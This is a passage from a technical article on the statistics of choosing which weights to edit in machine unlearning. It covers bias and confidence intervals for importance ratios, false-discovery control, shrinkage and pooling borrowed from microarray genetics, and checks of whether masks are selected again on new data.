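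The corrections matter more when a method uses the size of a score, as selective synaptic dampening does when it shrinks the selected weights. Its multiplier divides by the forget importance, so the bias now comes from the forget set. With eight forget examples and normal gradients, a multiplier that should be 0.05 averages 0.067 before any selection, so the weight loses 93.3% of its size on average instead of 95%. Multiplying by (*n* − 2)/*n*, where *n* is the number of forget examples, corrects this bias.

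Bias also matters more when many ratios are added up. Survey statisticians have this problem when they estimate a total from many small groups. If every group's bias has the same sign, the total over 100 groups has 100 times the bias of one group but only ten times the standard deviation. The same happens when FILA sums the ratios in a row. With 128 retain examples, the sum is inflated by about 1.6% if the row's gradients have a kurtosis of 3 and by roughly 15% if they have a kurtosis of 20, and averaging over thousands of weights doesn't reduce that difference.

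None of the sample-based corrections works for weight P, the earlier example with rare large gradients. When a sample of 128 passages contains none of these gradients, the sample variance is zero, so Beale's, Tin's and the jackknife corrections leave the score 101 times too high. When the sample contains exactly one, the uncorrected score is 28% too high, but Tin's correction makes it 97% too low. Over all samples, P's score still averages about 28 times the true score after Beale's or Tin's correction.

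### Fieller's interval

An interval is more useful than a small correction to the score because it shows how far off the score could be. The simplest way to build one is the delta method, which estimates the score's standard error from the first-order expansion, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The resulting interval is always symmetric and finite. Knottnerus and Scholtus (2019) warn that the usual variance formulas for ratio estimators can seriously underestimate the variance in small samples, which would make the interval too narrow.

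Fieller (1954) avoided having to find the variance of a ratio. If *R* is the true ratio, the difference $\bar y - R\bar x$ has an average of zero. When both sample averages are roughly normal, so is the difference. With separate samples, its variance is $v_y + R^2v_x$, where $v_y = s_y^2/n$ and $v_x = s_x^2/m$ are the estimated variances of the two averages. In about 95% of samples, therefore,

$$\frac{(\bar y - R\bar x)^2}{v_y + R^2 v_x} \le z^2, \qquad z = 1.96$$

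The interval consists of every value of *R* that satisfies this condition. Multiplying out gives a quadratic inequality:

$$(\bar x^2 - z^2v_x)\,R^2 - 2\bar x\bar y\,R + (\bar y^2 - z^2v_y) \le 0$$

To simplify the solution, let $a = z^2\hat c_r^2/m$ and $b = z^2\hat c_f^2/n$, which measure the noise in the denominator and in the numerator. If *a* is below 1, the limits are

$$\hat R\,\frac{1 \pm \sqrt{a+b-ab}}{1-a}$$

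von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, confirm that Fieller's method also works for two independent samples of different sizes. For small samples, they replace 1.96 with a slightly larger value from the *t* distribution.

The table gives derived 95% intervals for a score of 20, with 128 examples in each set and the same kurtosis in both.

| Kurtosis | Delta method | Fieller |
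|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.1 to 26.9 | 14.0 to 28.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 to 34.7 | 8.7 to 46 |
| 20 | −1.4 to 41 | 4.5 to 89 |
| 30 | −6.4 to 46 | 1.3 to 307 |
| 40 | −10.6 to 51 | every positive value |

For normal gradients, the exact interval from the F distribution is 14.1 to 28.3, very close to Fieller's. At higher kurtosis, the delta-method interval includes negative ratios, which are impossible here, and omits large ratios that are consistent with the data.

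### When the interval has no upper end

The upper limit grows as *a* approaches 1, because the formula divides by 1 − *a*. When *a* reaches 1, the retain average is only 1.96 standard errors above zero, so we can't distinguish it from zero at 95% confidence. Because the ratio divides by this average, it could then be arbitrarily large, and the interval has no upper limit. With 128 retain examples, this happens once $\hat c_r^2$ exceeds 128/3.84, or 33.3, which corresponds to a kurtosis of about 34. With 32 examples, it happens at a kurtosis of about 9. At a kurtosis of 100, the interval has an upper limit only if the retain set contains more than 380 examples.

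An interval with no upper limit can still be useful. Suppose the retain gradients have a kurtosis of 50 and the forget gradients are normal, with 128 examples of each. A score of 20 then gives an interval for the true ratio that starts at 8.5. A developer who only wants weights with ratios above 5 could accept this weight. But if both *a* and *b* are above 1, the interval contains every positive ratio, whatever the score.

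Any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level when the denominator may be close to zero, according to a theorem that Franz names after Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang. Franz adds that reporting only the finite intervals also breaks the guarantee, because the unbounded ones count among the 95% that contain the true value. A developer who discards every weight with an unbounded interval therefore can't assume that 95% of the remaining intervals contain the true ratio.

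Mean-squared gradients don't fully satisfy Fieller's assumptions. A single nonzero gradient proves that the true average is above zero, so an unbounded interval partly reflects the normal approximation. It is still a reasonable warning that a few passages supply most of the estimate. An interval that is too narrow is the more serious failure. If the forget importance is exact, the interval shrinks to a single wrong value in the 28% of samples that miss weight P's large gradients, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true ratio only about 72% of the time.

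Von Luxburg and Franz suggest an alternative for skewed and heavy-tailed data. They resample the data to find a separate interval for each average, then divide the ends of one interval by the opposite ends of the other. To guarantee 95% confidence for the ratio, each interval needs 97.5% confidence. This method doesn't assume normality, but resampling can't produce large gradients that were never in the sample, so it doesn't help with P either.

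Ratsimalahelo (2025), in *Re-examining confidence intervals for ratios of parameters*, identifies bias in the underlying estimates as one of the two main reasons the delta and Fieller methods fail. Mean-squared gradients don't have this bias unless the software averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them. If it does, the interval is for the wrong quantity.

Fieller's method suits GRIN particularly well because Anjarlekar and Pombra divide one average gradient by another. A developer can compute the interval for the signed ratio and then take absolute values. The interval is bounded only if the retain average's signal-to-noise ratio is above 1.96, which typically takes nearly four times as many examples as reaching 1. If the true retain average is zero, about 95% of samples give an unbounded interval, whatever the sample size. GRIN's damping constant still gives weights with unbounded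 intervals finite scores, so the scores alone don't reveal the problem.

Even accurate intervals don't remove the winner's curse. If 2.5% of the 95% intervals in a model with seven billion weights lie entirely above the true ratio, that affects 175 million weights, and a mask of the highest scores will tend to include them.

### Dividing the gradient budget

More data narrows the interval, but the two sets aren't equally easy to enlarge. Suppose a developer can afford a fixed number of per-example gradients and has plenty of text of both kinds. Minimizing the relative variance, $c_f^2/n + c_r^2/m$, gives

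$$\frac{n}{m} = \frac{c_f}{c_r}$$

If the gradients vary equally on both sets, half the budget should go to each. If the kurtosis is 3 on the forget set and 100 on the retain set, about seven-eighths should go to the retain set.

In practice, the forget set usually runs out of examples first. The TOFU benchmark, which Anjarlekar and Pombra use along with WMDP, assigns 1%, 5% or 10% of its facts about fictitious authors to the forget set, so there are 9 to 99 retain examples for each forget example. If a hazardous forget set is equally scarce and only a sample of a wider subject, and gradients vary equally on both sets, the forget set would account for 90% to 99% of the variance when all the data is used.

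The next table shows the exact results for 32 forget examples and normal gradients.

| Retain examples | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.7% | 40% |
| 128 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 320 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 25.0% |

The first few hundred retain examples remove most of the avoidable error. After that, the standard deviation stays close to 25%, the part that comes from the forget set. Using ten times as many retain examples as forget examples is a reasonable target in this case, because it brings the standard deviation within about 6% of its minimum. If the retain gradients had a kurtosis of 100, getting that close would require nearly 16,000 retain examples.

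That is a large sample, but the developer can reuse the result for every forget set. Using the same amount of computation on a larger retain set also reduces the bias directly, without the extra variance of a jackknife. To get below 25%, the developer needs more forget examples. 128 would lower the minimum to 12.5%, and 800 would lower it to 5%.

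## Ranking weights without an unstable division

Correcting the bias of a ratio rarely moves a weight far up or down the list. Other remedies change which weights rank highest, mostly by accounting for how noisy each score is. Several come from genetics. Around 2000, biologists began to use microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, to find genes that respond to a treatment. The simplest method was to divide each gene's activity after treatment by its activity without it and pick the genes with the largest changes.

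Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, measured the activity of 6,800 genes in human cells, four times after radiation and four times without. They estimated that 73% to 84% of the genes picked by the ratio of activity between the two conditions were false discoveries. Most genes had low activity, which the microarrays measured poorly, so large ratios often arose by chance.

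This example applies the remedies to five invented weights, with each weight's importance measured on 128 examples per set. The relative standard error is the standard error of an importance divided by the importance itself. With 128 examples, it is 12.5% for normally distributed gradients.

| Weight | Forget importance | Retain importance | Relative standard errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
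| A: used for all text | 40 | 40 | 12.5% and 12.5% | 1 |
| B: virology, large gradients | 60 | 5 | 12.5% and 12.5% | 12 |
| C: virology, medium gradients | 8 | 0.4 | 12.5% and 12.5% | 20 |
| D: tiny, noisy denominator | 0.5 | 0.005 | 50% and 70% | 100 |
| E: virology, small gradients | 0.09 | 0.003 | 12.5% and 12.5% | 30 |

The ratio puts D first, although D's score is by far the least certain.

### Subtracting instead of dividing

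A weight's ratio is above α exactly when $F_i^f - \alpha F_i^r$ is positive, so a developer can select the same weights by subtracting, which avoids division by zero. SSD and its loss-free variant, both by Foster and colleagues, select weights this way.

The order changes once we divide the difference, or contrast, by its standard error:

$$z_i = \frac{F_i^f - \alpha F_i^r}{\sqrt{v_i^f + \alpha^2 v_i^r}}$$

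Here $v_i^f$ and $v_i^r$ are the estimated variances of the two importances. With α = 5, D's difference is 0.475 and its standard error is 0.25, so *z* is 1.9. E scores 6.6, C 5.8 and B 4.3, which puts D fourth. A retain importance near zero can't make *z* arbitrarily large, because *z* then approaches the forget importance divided by its standard error. That limit is 2 for D and 8 for the other weights.

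If all weights have the same relative standard errors, *z* always rises with the ratio, so both rank the weights in the same order. Computing *z* mostly requires extra memory, because the developer has to store sums of the gradients' fourth powers for both sets. These take about 56 gigabytes for seven billion weights at four bytes per number. None of the unlearning methods described so far divides by a standard error, so using this contrast to locate hazardous knowledge is a proposal.

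### Choosing a cutoff for billions of tests

Each *z* gives a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that high if the true ratio were only α. The usual cutoff of 0.05 is useless at this scale, because it would let through 350 million of seven billion such weights. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected weights that don't belong. The developer chooses a limit *q*, sorts all *M* *p*-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest *k* for which

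$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\,q$$

The mask then consists of the *k* weights with the smallest *p*-values. At most *M* weights are unrelated, and each has a chance of about *kq*/*M* of passing, so we expect no more than *kq* false discoveries among the *k* selected.

Smaller masks need stronger evidence. With *q* = 10%, a mask of 1% of the weights requires a *p*-value of 0.001, or a *z* of 3.1. A mask of 7,000 weights out of seven billion requires a *z* of 5.2. But with 32 forget examples and normally distributed gradients, the relative standard error is 25%, so *z* can't exceed about 4. The procedure would select either no weights or at least 2.2 million. Tusher and colleagues had a similar problem because their eight measurements allowed only coarse *p*-values. The procedure selected either no genes or 300, depending on how they defined the *p*-value.

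These figures also rely on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where it is inaccurate for averages of squares. If the gradients are normal with a mean of zero, an exact test compares the ratio divided by α with the F distribution. Every weight has the same sample sizes, so the exact *p*-values rank the weights in the same order as the ratio does. Controlling the false discovery rate then affects only how many weights are selected.

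The choice of α also matters. In *Topconfects*, Harrison, Pattison and colleagues (2019) compared tumors with normal tissue from 97 breast cancer patients, and 13,784 of 17,932 genes passed a test for any difference. With enough passages, a large share of a model's weights would probably also differ between virology papers and encyclopedia text, so a test with α = 1 would do little to locate hazardous knowledge. In *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, McCarthy and Smyth (2009) designed a test for whether a gene's ratio exceeds a chosen minimum, which is equivalent to setting α to 5 or 10.

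Correlation between weights is harder to deal with. Harrison and colleagues use a form of the procedure that assumes genes are independent, but a developer scores every weight on the same passages, so one unusual passage can push thousands of correlated weights over the cutoff together. Suppose 1,000 weights unrelated to the hazardous knowledge each have a 0.1% chance of passing. On average one passes, whether or not they are correlated. If they are independent, more than three will rarely pass. If they always move together, none pass in 999 samples out of 1,000, and all of them pass in the remaining one. A limit on the average is therefore a poor guide to the single mask that the developer will use.

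A stricter version of the procedure is valid under any form of correlation. It divides *q* by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*, which is about 23 for seven billion weights, so it would leave out many weights that belong in the mask.

To estimate false discoveries, Tusher and colleagues shuffled the "irradiated" and "unirradiated" labels on their measurements in 36 balanced ways, recalculated all the scores each time, and counted how many genes passed the cutoff. At their strictest cutoff, 46 genes passed with the real labels and an average of 8.4 with shuffled ones, for an estimated false discovery rate of 18%.

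A developer could shuffle whole passages between the forget and retain sets, which preserves the correlations between weights. Each shuffle needs another 28 gigabytes if it covers seven billion weights, but a random sample of a million weights would be enough to estimate the rate for all but the smallest masks. Shuffling imitates a model in which the two sets don't differ, so it tests α = 1 and not a higher threshold.

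### Adding a constant chosen from the data

Dividing by a standard error is still a division. If a weight's squared gradients happen to be nearly equal within each sample, its standard error is close to zero and *z* becomes enormous. Tusher and colleagues therefore added a constant to the denominator in their method, Significance Analysis of Microarrays (SAM). *A comprehensive evaluation of SAM, the SAM R-package and a simple modification* gives the score as

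$$d_i = \frac{\bar x_i - \bar y_i}{s_i + s_0}$$

where $\bar x_i$ and $\bar y_i$ are gene *i*'s average activity under the two conditions, $s_i$ measures its scatter, and $s_0$ is the constant. Tusher and colleagues chose $s_0$ so that the spread of the scores depended as little as possible on $s_i$. At the strictest cutoff, leaving it out raised the estimated false discovery rate from 18% to 28%. When they checked 11 of SAM's genes with a different laboratory technique, only one result contradicted SAM.

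Unlearning methods already add constants, such as GRIN's damping constant, to the retain importance rather than to a standard error. Adding 0.05 to the retain importances of the five weights lowers D's ratio from 100 to 9.1. It also lowers E's from 30 to 1.7, although E is specific to virology and accurately measured. Such a constant lowers the ratio most for weights with small retain importances, whether or not their gradients are noisy. It leaves the order unchanged only if it is too small to matter or if the weights have similar retain importances.

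Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, offers a way to calculate how large a constant should be. He replaces each gene's sample variance with a weighted average of that variance and a typical one:

$$\tilde s_i^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + d\,s_i^2}{d_0 + d}$$

In this formula, $s_0^2$ is the typical variance, *d* is the number of independent observations behind the gene's own variance, and $d_0$ is the number of observations the typical variance counts for. Each gene keeps its own variance if $d_0$ is zero, and all genes get the typical variance if it is infinite. Smyth estimates $d_0$ from the data, and it is large when the genes' true variances are similar.

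A mean-squared gradient is itself a variance around zero, so we can apply the formula directly to the retain importance. With *m* retain examples and a typical importance of $F_0$, the score becomes

$$\frac{F_i^f}{\tilde F_i^r} = \frac{m+d_0}{m}\cdot\frac{F_i^f}{F_i^r + d_0F_0/m}$$

The first factor is the same for every weight, so this is a ratio with a damping constant of $d_0F_0/m$. The constant shrinks as the retain set grows, which is appropriate because a well-measured denominator needs less damping. If the true log importances have a standard deviation of 1.1, as in the earlier example on reliability, and the gradients are normal, Smyth's method gives a $d_0$ of about 2.5. The damping constant is then 2% of the typical importance with 128 retain examples and 31% with eight.

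That is too small to correct the score of weight P, the earlier example with rare large gradients. If the typical importance is 1 and none of the 128 sampled passages produces those gradients, P's score is still about 34 times too high, instead of 101 times.

Smyth tested moderated variances on zebrafish with a mutation in a known gene. His score put both copies of that gene at the top of the list, but neither the plain ratio nor the version without moderation did. The experiment used only four microarrays, so each gene's variance was very uncertain, and his method gave the typical variance slightly more weight than the gene's own. The benefit should be smaller for a developer with hundreds of passages, unless the gradients are heavy-tailed.

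### Log ratios and shrinkage

Taking the logarithm of every ratio doesn't change the order of the weights, but it stops the noise from growing with the ratio. With 128 normally distributed gradients in each set, the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.18 whether the true ratio is 1 or 100.

The logarithm of an average of squares is slightly too low in small samples. Smyth gives the exact bias for normal data, which is close to −1/*n* for *n* observations, so the corrected log ratio is

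$$\ell_i = \log\frac{F_i^f}{F_i^r} + \frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{m}$$

The two corrections cancel when the forget and retain sets are the same size. With 128 forget examples and eight retain examples, the uncorrected log ratio is about 0.12 too high, but this error is the same for every weight, so it doesn't affect the ranking. For other distributions, 1/*n* becomes $\hat c_f^2/2n$ and 1/*m* becomes $\hat c_r^2/2m$, which differ between weights and can change the order. These corrections would lower D's ratio only from 100 to 89. The log ratio is undefined for a weight whose importance is zero on either set.

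Shrinkage has a much larger effect. The formula for the winner's curse gives a weight's expected true log ratio, and we can now give each weight its own error variance, $s_i^2$:

$$\tilde\ell_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(\ell_i-\mu)$$

As before, μ is the average log ratio and τ² is the variance of the true log ratios. A developer can estimate τ² by subtracting the average error variance from the observed variance. If the noise is the same for every weight, all scores move towards μ by the same proportion and keep their order. If it differs, the noisiest scores move by the largest proportion. With a typical ratio of 1 and a τ of 1, D falls from 100 to 14, E from 30 to 27, C from 20 to 18 and B from 12 to 11. This puts D in third place. Unlike the added constant, shrinkage hardly affects E.

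Simulations in genetics confirm that the benefit of these remedies depends on how much the noise varies between genes. Smyth measured the probability that a gene with a real change would rank above one without. This probability was 0.69 for the plain log ratio and 0.75 for his moderated score when the noise varied widely, but 0.77 for both when it was nearly uniform. Harrison and colleagues compared seven ranking methods. The plain log ratio came last when the noise varied widely, but did well in a second simulation designed to resemble real cancer data.

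McCarthy and Smyth's results show the risk of dividing a contrast by a poorly estimated standard error. From a set of 99 repeated microarrays, they used two arrays at a time to rank genes and the other 97 to determine which genes had changed at least twofold. The plain ratio scored 0.982 and their own method 0.983, but an ordinary contrast divided by each gene's own standard error scored only 0.785 on the same measure. Standard errors from two microarrays are extremely unreliable. Those from 128 passages should be much better, but they depend on fourth powers of the gradients, so a few extreme passages can still dominate them.

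A developer can check whether shrinkage is worthwhile by comparing estimated relative standard errors across weights. If they are all close to 12.5%, the ratio already ranks the weights well. Nobody seems to have tried the moderated variances or this kind of shrinkage in unlearning.

### Scores with a ceiling

Some methods keep the score bounded by adding the forget importance to the denominator. PerTA's forget share, without its constants, is $R_i/(1+R_i)$. Its slope, $1/(1+R_i)^2$, is always positive, so the share ranks the weights exactly as the ratio does. D still ranks first, with a share of 0.990, ahead of E at 0.968.

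The same is true of relative density ratios, which statisticians use to compare two probability distributions by dividing one density by a mixture of both. Applied to importances, this gives the same formula as SSD's ratio, $R_i/(pR_i+1-p)$, where *p* is now the share of the forget importance in the mixture. The ceiling is again 1/*p*, and setting *p* to one half gives twice the forget share. None of these versions can improve a mask of fixed size.

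A ceiling does help when a method uses the size of a score. In the earlier example of FILA, one faulty ratio of 10,000 made every entry in its row count 1.9 times as much as it should. With *p* = 5%, the faulty score would be 20 and the error would be 0.2%.

PerTA uses the share to decide how far to move each weight, so it benefits in the same way. When Cai and colleagues estimated the shares from only 20% of the examples, the results were comparable to those from the full data. This suggests that PerTA tolerates a fair amount of noise, although the test used facts about fictitious authors, not hazardous knowledge. PerTA's constants do change the ranking, because they move the shares of weights with very small gradients on both sets towards one half. D and E would both fall if the constants were large enough.

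Cai and colleagues also tried a version based on the softmax function, which depends only on the difference between the two absolute average gradients:

$$\frac{e^{|\bar g_i^f|}}{e^{|\bar g_i^f|}+e^{|\bar g_i^r|}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(|\bar g_i^f|-|\bar g_i^r|)}}$$

The softmax version is a contrast with α = 1 and no standard error. It worked, but less well than the share, possibly because of the gradients' scale. If the average gradients are 0.01 and 0.001, the share is 0.91 but the softmax version is 0.502. With gradients this small, nearly every weight would move by about half the full amount.

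### Ranking by a confidence bound

Another way to account for noise is to rank weights by one end of a confidence interval for the ratio. The lower end is the cautious choice for unlearning, because a weight then scores highly only if its ratio is probably high. The table uses the lower end of Fieller's 95% interval.

| Weight | Ratio | Contrast, α = 5 | Ratio with 0.05 added | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
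| A | 1 | −6.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 12 | 4.3 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| C | 20 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| D | 100 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| E | 30 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 21.0 |

The lower bound and the contrast give the same order here, but the bound is easier to interpret because it is still a ratio. Both need the same extra memory. If all weights have the same relative standard errors, every bound is the same fraction of its ratio (0.70 in this example), so the bounds rank the weights in the same order as the ratios.

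For very noisy weights, the bound depends heavily on the approximation used to calculate it. An interval calculated on the log scale from the same standard errors gives D a lower bound of 18.5 instead of 2.0, which would rank it second. A developer who gets such different bounds should treat the weight as unmeasured and either collect more examples or leave it alone.

In the simulations by Harrison and colleagues, ranking by the end of the interval closer to no change worked well, except when there were very few measurements and the noise varied widely. This ranking doesn't control false discoveries, so they developed a version that does. For each gene, it reports the largest threshold for change at which the gene would still pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Chance still affected the results, and one gene rose from 45th place to third when they used ten of the 97 cancer patients.

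Researchers who prune neural networks, which means deleting weights to make a model smaller, have used uncertainty in the opposite direction. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *PLATON*, found that importance estimates for single weights varied by orders of magnitude during training, because each estimate came from a small batch. They score a weight by

$$S_i = \bar I_i \times \bar U_i$$

where $\bar I_i$ is a running average of the weight's estimated importance and $\bar U_i$ is a running average of how far the latest estimate differs from it. They delete the weights with the lowest scores, so an uncertain weight is more likely to survive. After they deleted 80% of the weights in BERT, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another was 68.6%, compared with 65.7% for the best of four other methods and 69.3% for the full model.

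Zhang and colleagues favor uncertain weights because deleting an important weight does more harm than keeping a useless one. In unlearning, the developer edits the highest-scoring weights, so using their score would make uncertain weights more likely to be changed instead of protecting them. A cautious developer could divide by the uncertainty instead of multiplying. But editing cautiously also leaves more weights untouched, and some of them may hold hazardous knowledge. A developer who would accept a less capable model to make sure the knowledge is gone has a reason to use the upper bound. No unlearning method described here ranks weights by either bound.

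### Pooling weights into larger groups

A developer can also reduce noise by scoring groups of weights. For a group *G*, such as all the weights attached to one neuron, the pooled score is

$$R_G = \frac{\sum_{i\in G}F_i^f}{\sum_{i\in G}F_i^r}$$

When weights are pooled into groups, one tiny denominator no longer matters, because it is added to the retain importances of all the other weights in the group. Pooling adds almost no computation and reduces the memory needed for the scores. It removes any ranking of weights within a group, and it leaves the order of the groups unchanged only if the alternative was already a score for whole groups.

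Pooling a neuron's weights improves precision less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. For a neuron with 4,096 weights of equal importance, pooling divides the relative standard error by 64 if the errors are independent, but by only about three if they have a correlation of 0.1.

Pooling can also hide the weights the developer is looking for. Suppose 40 of the neuron's 4,096 weights have a true ratio of 20, the others have a ratio of 1, and all have the same retain importance. The neuron's pooled ratio is then only 1.19. Pooling therefore works best if hazardous knowledge occupies whole neurons or layers, and poorly if it occupies scattered weights.

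Researchers have tried pooling in unlearning at both of these levels. Pochinkov and Schoots score neurons by their activations. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Forgetting Knowledge Localization and Isolation for Continual Forgetting of Pre-trained Vision Models*, score entire layers of image-recognition models:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(WC_FW^\top)}{\operatorname{Tr}(WC_RW^\top)}\cdot\frac{\lVert C_R\rVert}{\lVert C_F\rVert}$$

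*W* is the layer's weight matrix, and $C_F$ and $C_R$ are the covariance matrices of its inputs on the forget and retain sets. The first fraction compares how much the layer's outputs vary on the two sets, and the second adjusts for how much its inputs vary. Within the highest-scoring layers, Yang and colleagues subtract instead of dividing. They calculate $WC_R - \alpha WC_F$ and use its largest components to choose which part of the layer to retrain.

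Yang and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model, removing 20 people at a time in four rounds. Accuracy averaged 75.0% on the people to keep and 0.1% on those to forget, compared with 71.6% and 3.1% for GS-LoRA, an earlier method for the same task. They also changed the training loss, so the scoring may account for only part of the improvement.

Normalizing within layers is a milder option that keeps a score for every weight. Dividing by the largest ratio in each layer is a poor way to do this, because that value is the most exposed to noise. A more robust version subtracts the layer's median log ratio and divides by the typical distance from that median:

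$$u_i = \frac{\ell_i - \operatorname{median}_L(\ell)}{\operatorname{median}_L\left|\ell-\operatorname{median}_L(\ell)\right|}$$

A single false score of 2,000 has almost no effect on either median. Normalizing preserves the order within each layer and changes only comparisons between layers. This is useful if some layers have higher or more variable ratios for reasons unrelated to virology. But if a few layers hold most of the hazardous knowledge, normalizing hides the difference and sends some edits to layers that don't need them.

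## Checking whether the same weights are selected again

The rankings in the previous section depend on error estimates that come from the same sample as the scores. A more direct test of a mask is to recompute it from different data and count how many of the same weights are selected again. Five checks, each changing something different, are worth running before editing a model.

| Check | What changes | Bad result | Likely meaning |
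|---|---|---|---|
| Split halves | Which documents are in the sample | Overlap near chance | Too few documents for this mask density |
| Bootstrap | The same, judged weight by weight | A weight is selected only some of the time | Its score depends on a few documents |
| Shuffled labels | Which documents count as hazardous | Overlap as high as with the real labels | The mask picks weights with noisy gradients |
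| Second forget set | Source and format of the hazardous text | Much lower overlap than between halves | The mask follows the source, not the subject |
| Retrained models | Random choices during training | Results differ widely between models | A success on one model may not carry over |

The developer can run the first three checks without computing new gradients if they store each document's squared gradients for one million randomly chosen weights. This takes about one gigabyte for 256 documents.

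### Two halves of the data

The developer randomly splits the forget documents into two halves and does the same with the retain documents. They then compute one mask from each pair of forget and retain halves, using the same density for both, and measure the Jaccard overlap between the two masks. All passages from one paper must go into the same half, because they aren't independent and dividing them between halves would inflate the overlap. Averaging the overlap over about 20 random splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

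Two random masks of density *q* have *q*² of all weights in common and together cover 2*q* − *q*², so the overlap expected by chance is

$$J_0 = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

Two random selections of weights would have an expected Jaccard overlap (the weights in both selections divided by the weights in either) of one third at a density of 50%, but only 0.5% at a density of 1%. At GRIN's largest density, 80%, the expected overlap is two thirds, so an observed overlap of 0.7 would be barely above chance.

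We can also calculate the overlap expected at a given reliability if we assume that the true log ratios and their errors are normally distributed and that all weights are equally noisy. The reliabilities in the table are for scores computed from the full data, which are more reliable than scores from either half.

| Mask density | Chance | Full-data reliability 0.5 | Full-data reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
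| 50% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

For a 1% mask, an overlap of 0.25 corresponds to a reliability of 0.9, at which about two thirds of the weights in the full-data mask belong there. An overlap of 0.44 at 50% density indicates lower reliability, even though the overlap is higher. The two halves also give a direct estimate of reliability. If their log ratios have a correlation of *r* across weights, the full-data scores have a reliability of about 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

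Dividing the overlap by chance doesn't make overlaps at different densities comparable either. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares the circuits found with different random seeds, where a circuit is a small set of connections that a language model uses for a particular task. The overlap was 0.53 on one task, which was 205 times chance, and 0.76 on another, which was only 45 times chance. A developer should report the overlap, the density and the chance level together.

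With a fixed threshold like SSD's, the two halves can give masks of different sizes. If one mask covers 1% of the weights and the other covers 3%, the overlap can't exceed one third, even if the larger mask contains all of the smaller one. The share of the smaller mask that lies inside the larger one is more informative in that case.

### How often each weight is selected

Bootstrapping lets the developer judge single weights, whereas split halves describe only the mask as a whole. The developer draws documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, recomputes the mask, and repeats this 100 times or more. A weight's selection frequency is the share of these masks that include it. A weight that appears in 95 of 100 masks is a much more reliable candidate than one that appears in 40.

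Keeping only weights that every mask includes may be too strict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found under five input conditions. The connections present in at least three of the five recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, while those present in all five did much worse.

Bootstrap masks agree with one another more than masks from new documents would, because they all come from the same sample and share its errors. At a density of 50% and a reliability of 0.5, the normal model gives an overlap of 0.50 between masks from two new samples of the full size. Two bootstrap masks overestimate this overlap at 0.58, while split halves underestimate it at 0.44 because each mask uses only half the data.

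Researchers find circuits much as unlearning methods find weights, by averaging a score over examples and keeping the highest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used the bootstrap on circuits, resampling the data 100 times for three tasks and three language models with up to about a billion weights. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56. One reason it was not higher is that scores based on gradients are noisy. In GPT-2 small, the coefficient of variation across inputs was typically about 0.5 for a connection's exact effect, but often above 1 for the gradient approximation.

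Circuits from new data sets (0.79) or paraphrased prompts (0.80) had higher overlaps. That is surprising, since new data sets share no sampling errors. The averages may not be comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average bootstrap overlap is above 0.8. For weight masks, this threshold would be far stricter at low densities. In the normal model, an overlap of 0.8 requires a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of scores at 50% density, but more than 0.99 at 1%. Few developers could reach that correlation with a mask small enough to count as local.

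A better scoring rule can raise the overlap without more data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found from each sample. Their scoring rule gave overlaps at least as high as the standard rule's, and often higher. Its circuits reproduced the model's behavior about as well as the standard rule's did, so the added stability didn't come from choosing irrelevant connections.

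### Shuffling the labels

The chance formula assumes that every weight is equally likely to enter a mask by accident, but noisy weights are more likely to enter, and they tend to be noisy in both halves of the data. Suppose that no weight is specific to the forget set, but a tenth of the weights have errors ten times larger than the rest. A 1% mask then comes almost entirely from the noisy tenth, and two such masks overlap by 5.3%. That is more than ten times the chance level, although neither mask contains any information about virology.

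Shuffling the labels gives a fairer comparison. Within each half of the data, the developer pools the forget and retain documents, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes a mask as if the first group were the forget set. The overlap between the two halves' masks then shows how much agreement noise alone produces. The overlap with the true labels should be clearly higher than the shuffled overlap in nearly all of 20 or more shuffles. If it isn't, the mask mostly contains weights whose gradients vary a lot.

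*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) shows why a baseline matters. The circuits it found under different analytic choices had an instability of 0.27, on a scale based on Jaccard overlap. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.42, so the discovered circuits carried some information, but 0.27 would have looked more impressive without that comparison.

Comparing a mask with a random mask can't show whether the same weights would be selected again, because any mask, even a perfect one, overlaps with an independent random mask at the chance level. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, using masks of the weights with the largest forget gradients in an image classifier. At mask densities from 10% to 70%, the overlap matched the chance formula to within 0.0005, and they concluded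 that the masks were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The result confirms the formula but doesn't show how good the masks were.

In another, more revealing test, they kept the forget images, gave them wrong class labels, and recomputed the masks. At 50% density, the new masks overlapped the originals by 0.67 and 0.73 on two image collections, about twice the chance level. Much of the selection therefore depended on which images were in the sample rather than on the labels the network was supposed to forget.

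### A second forget set on the same subject

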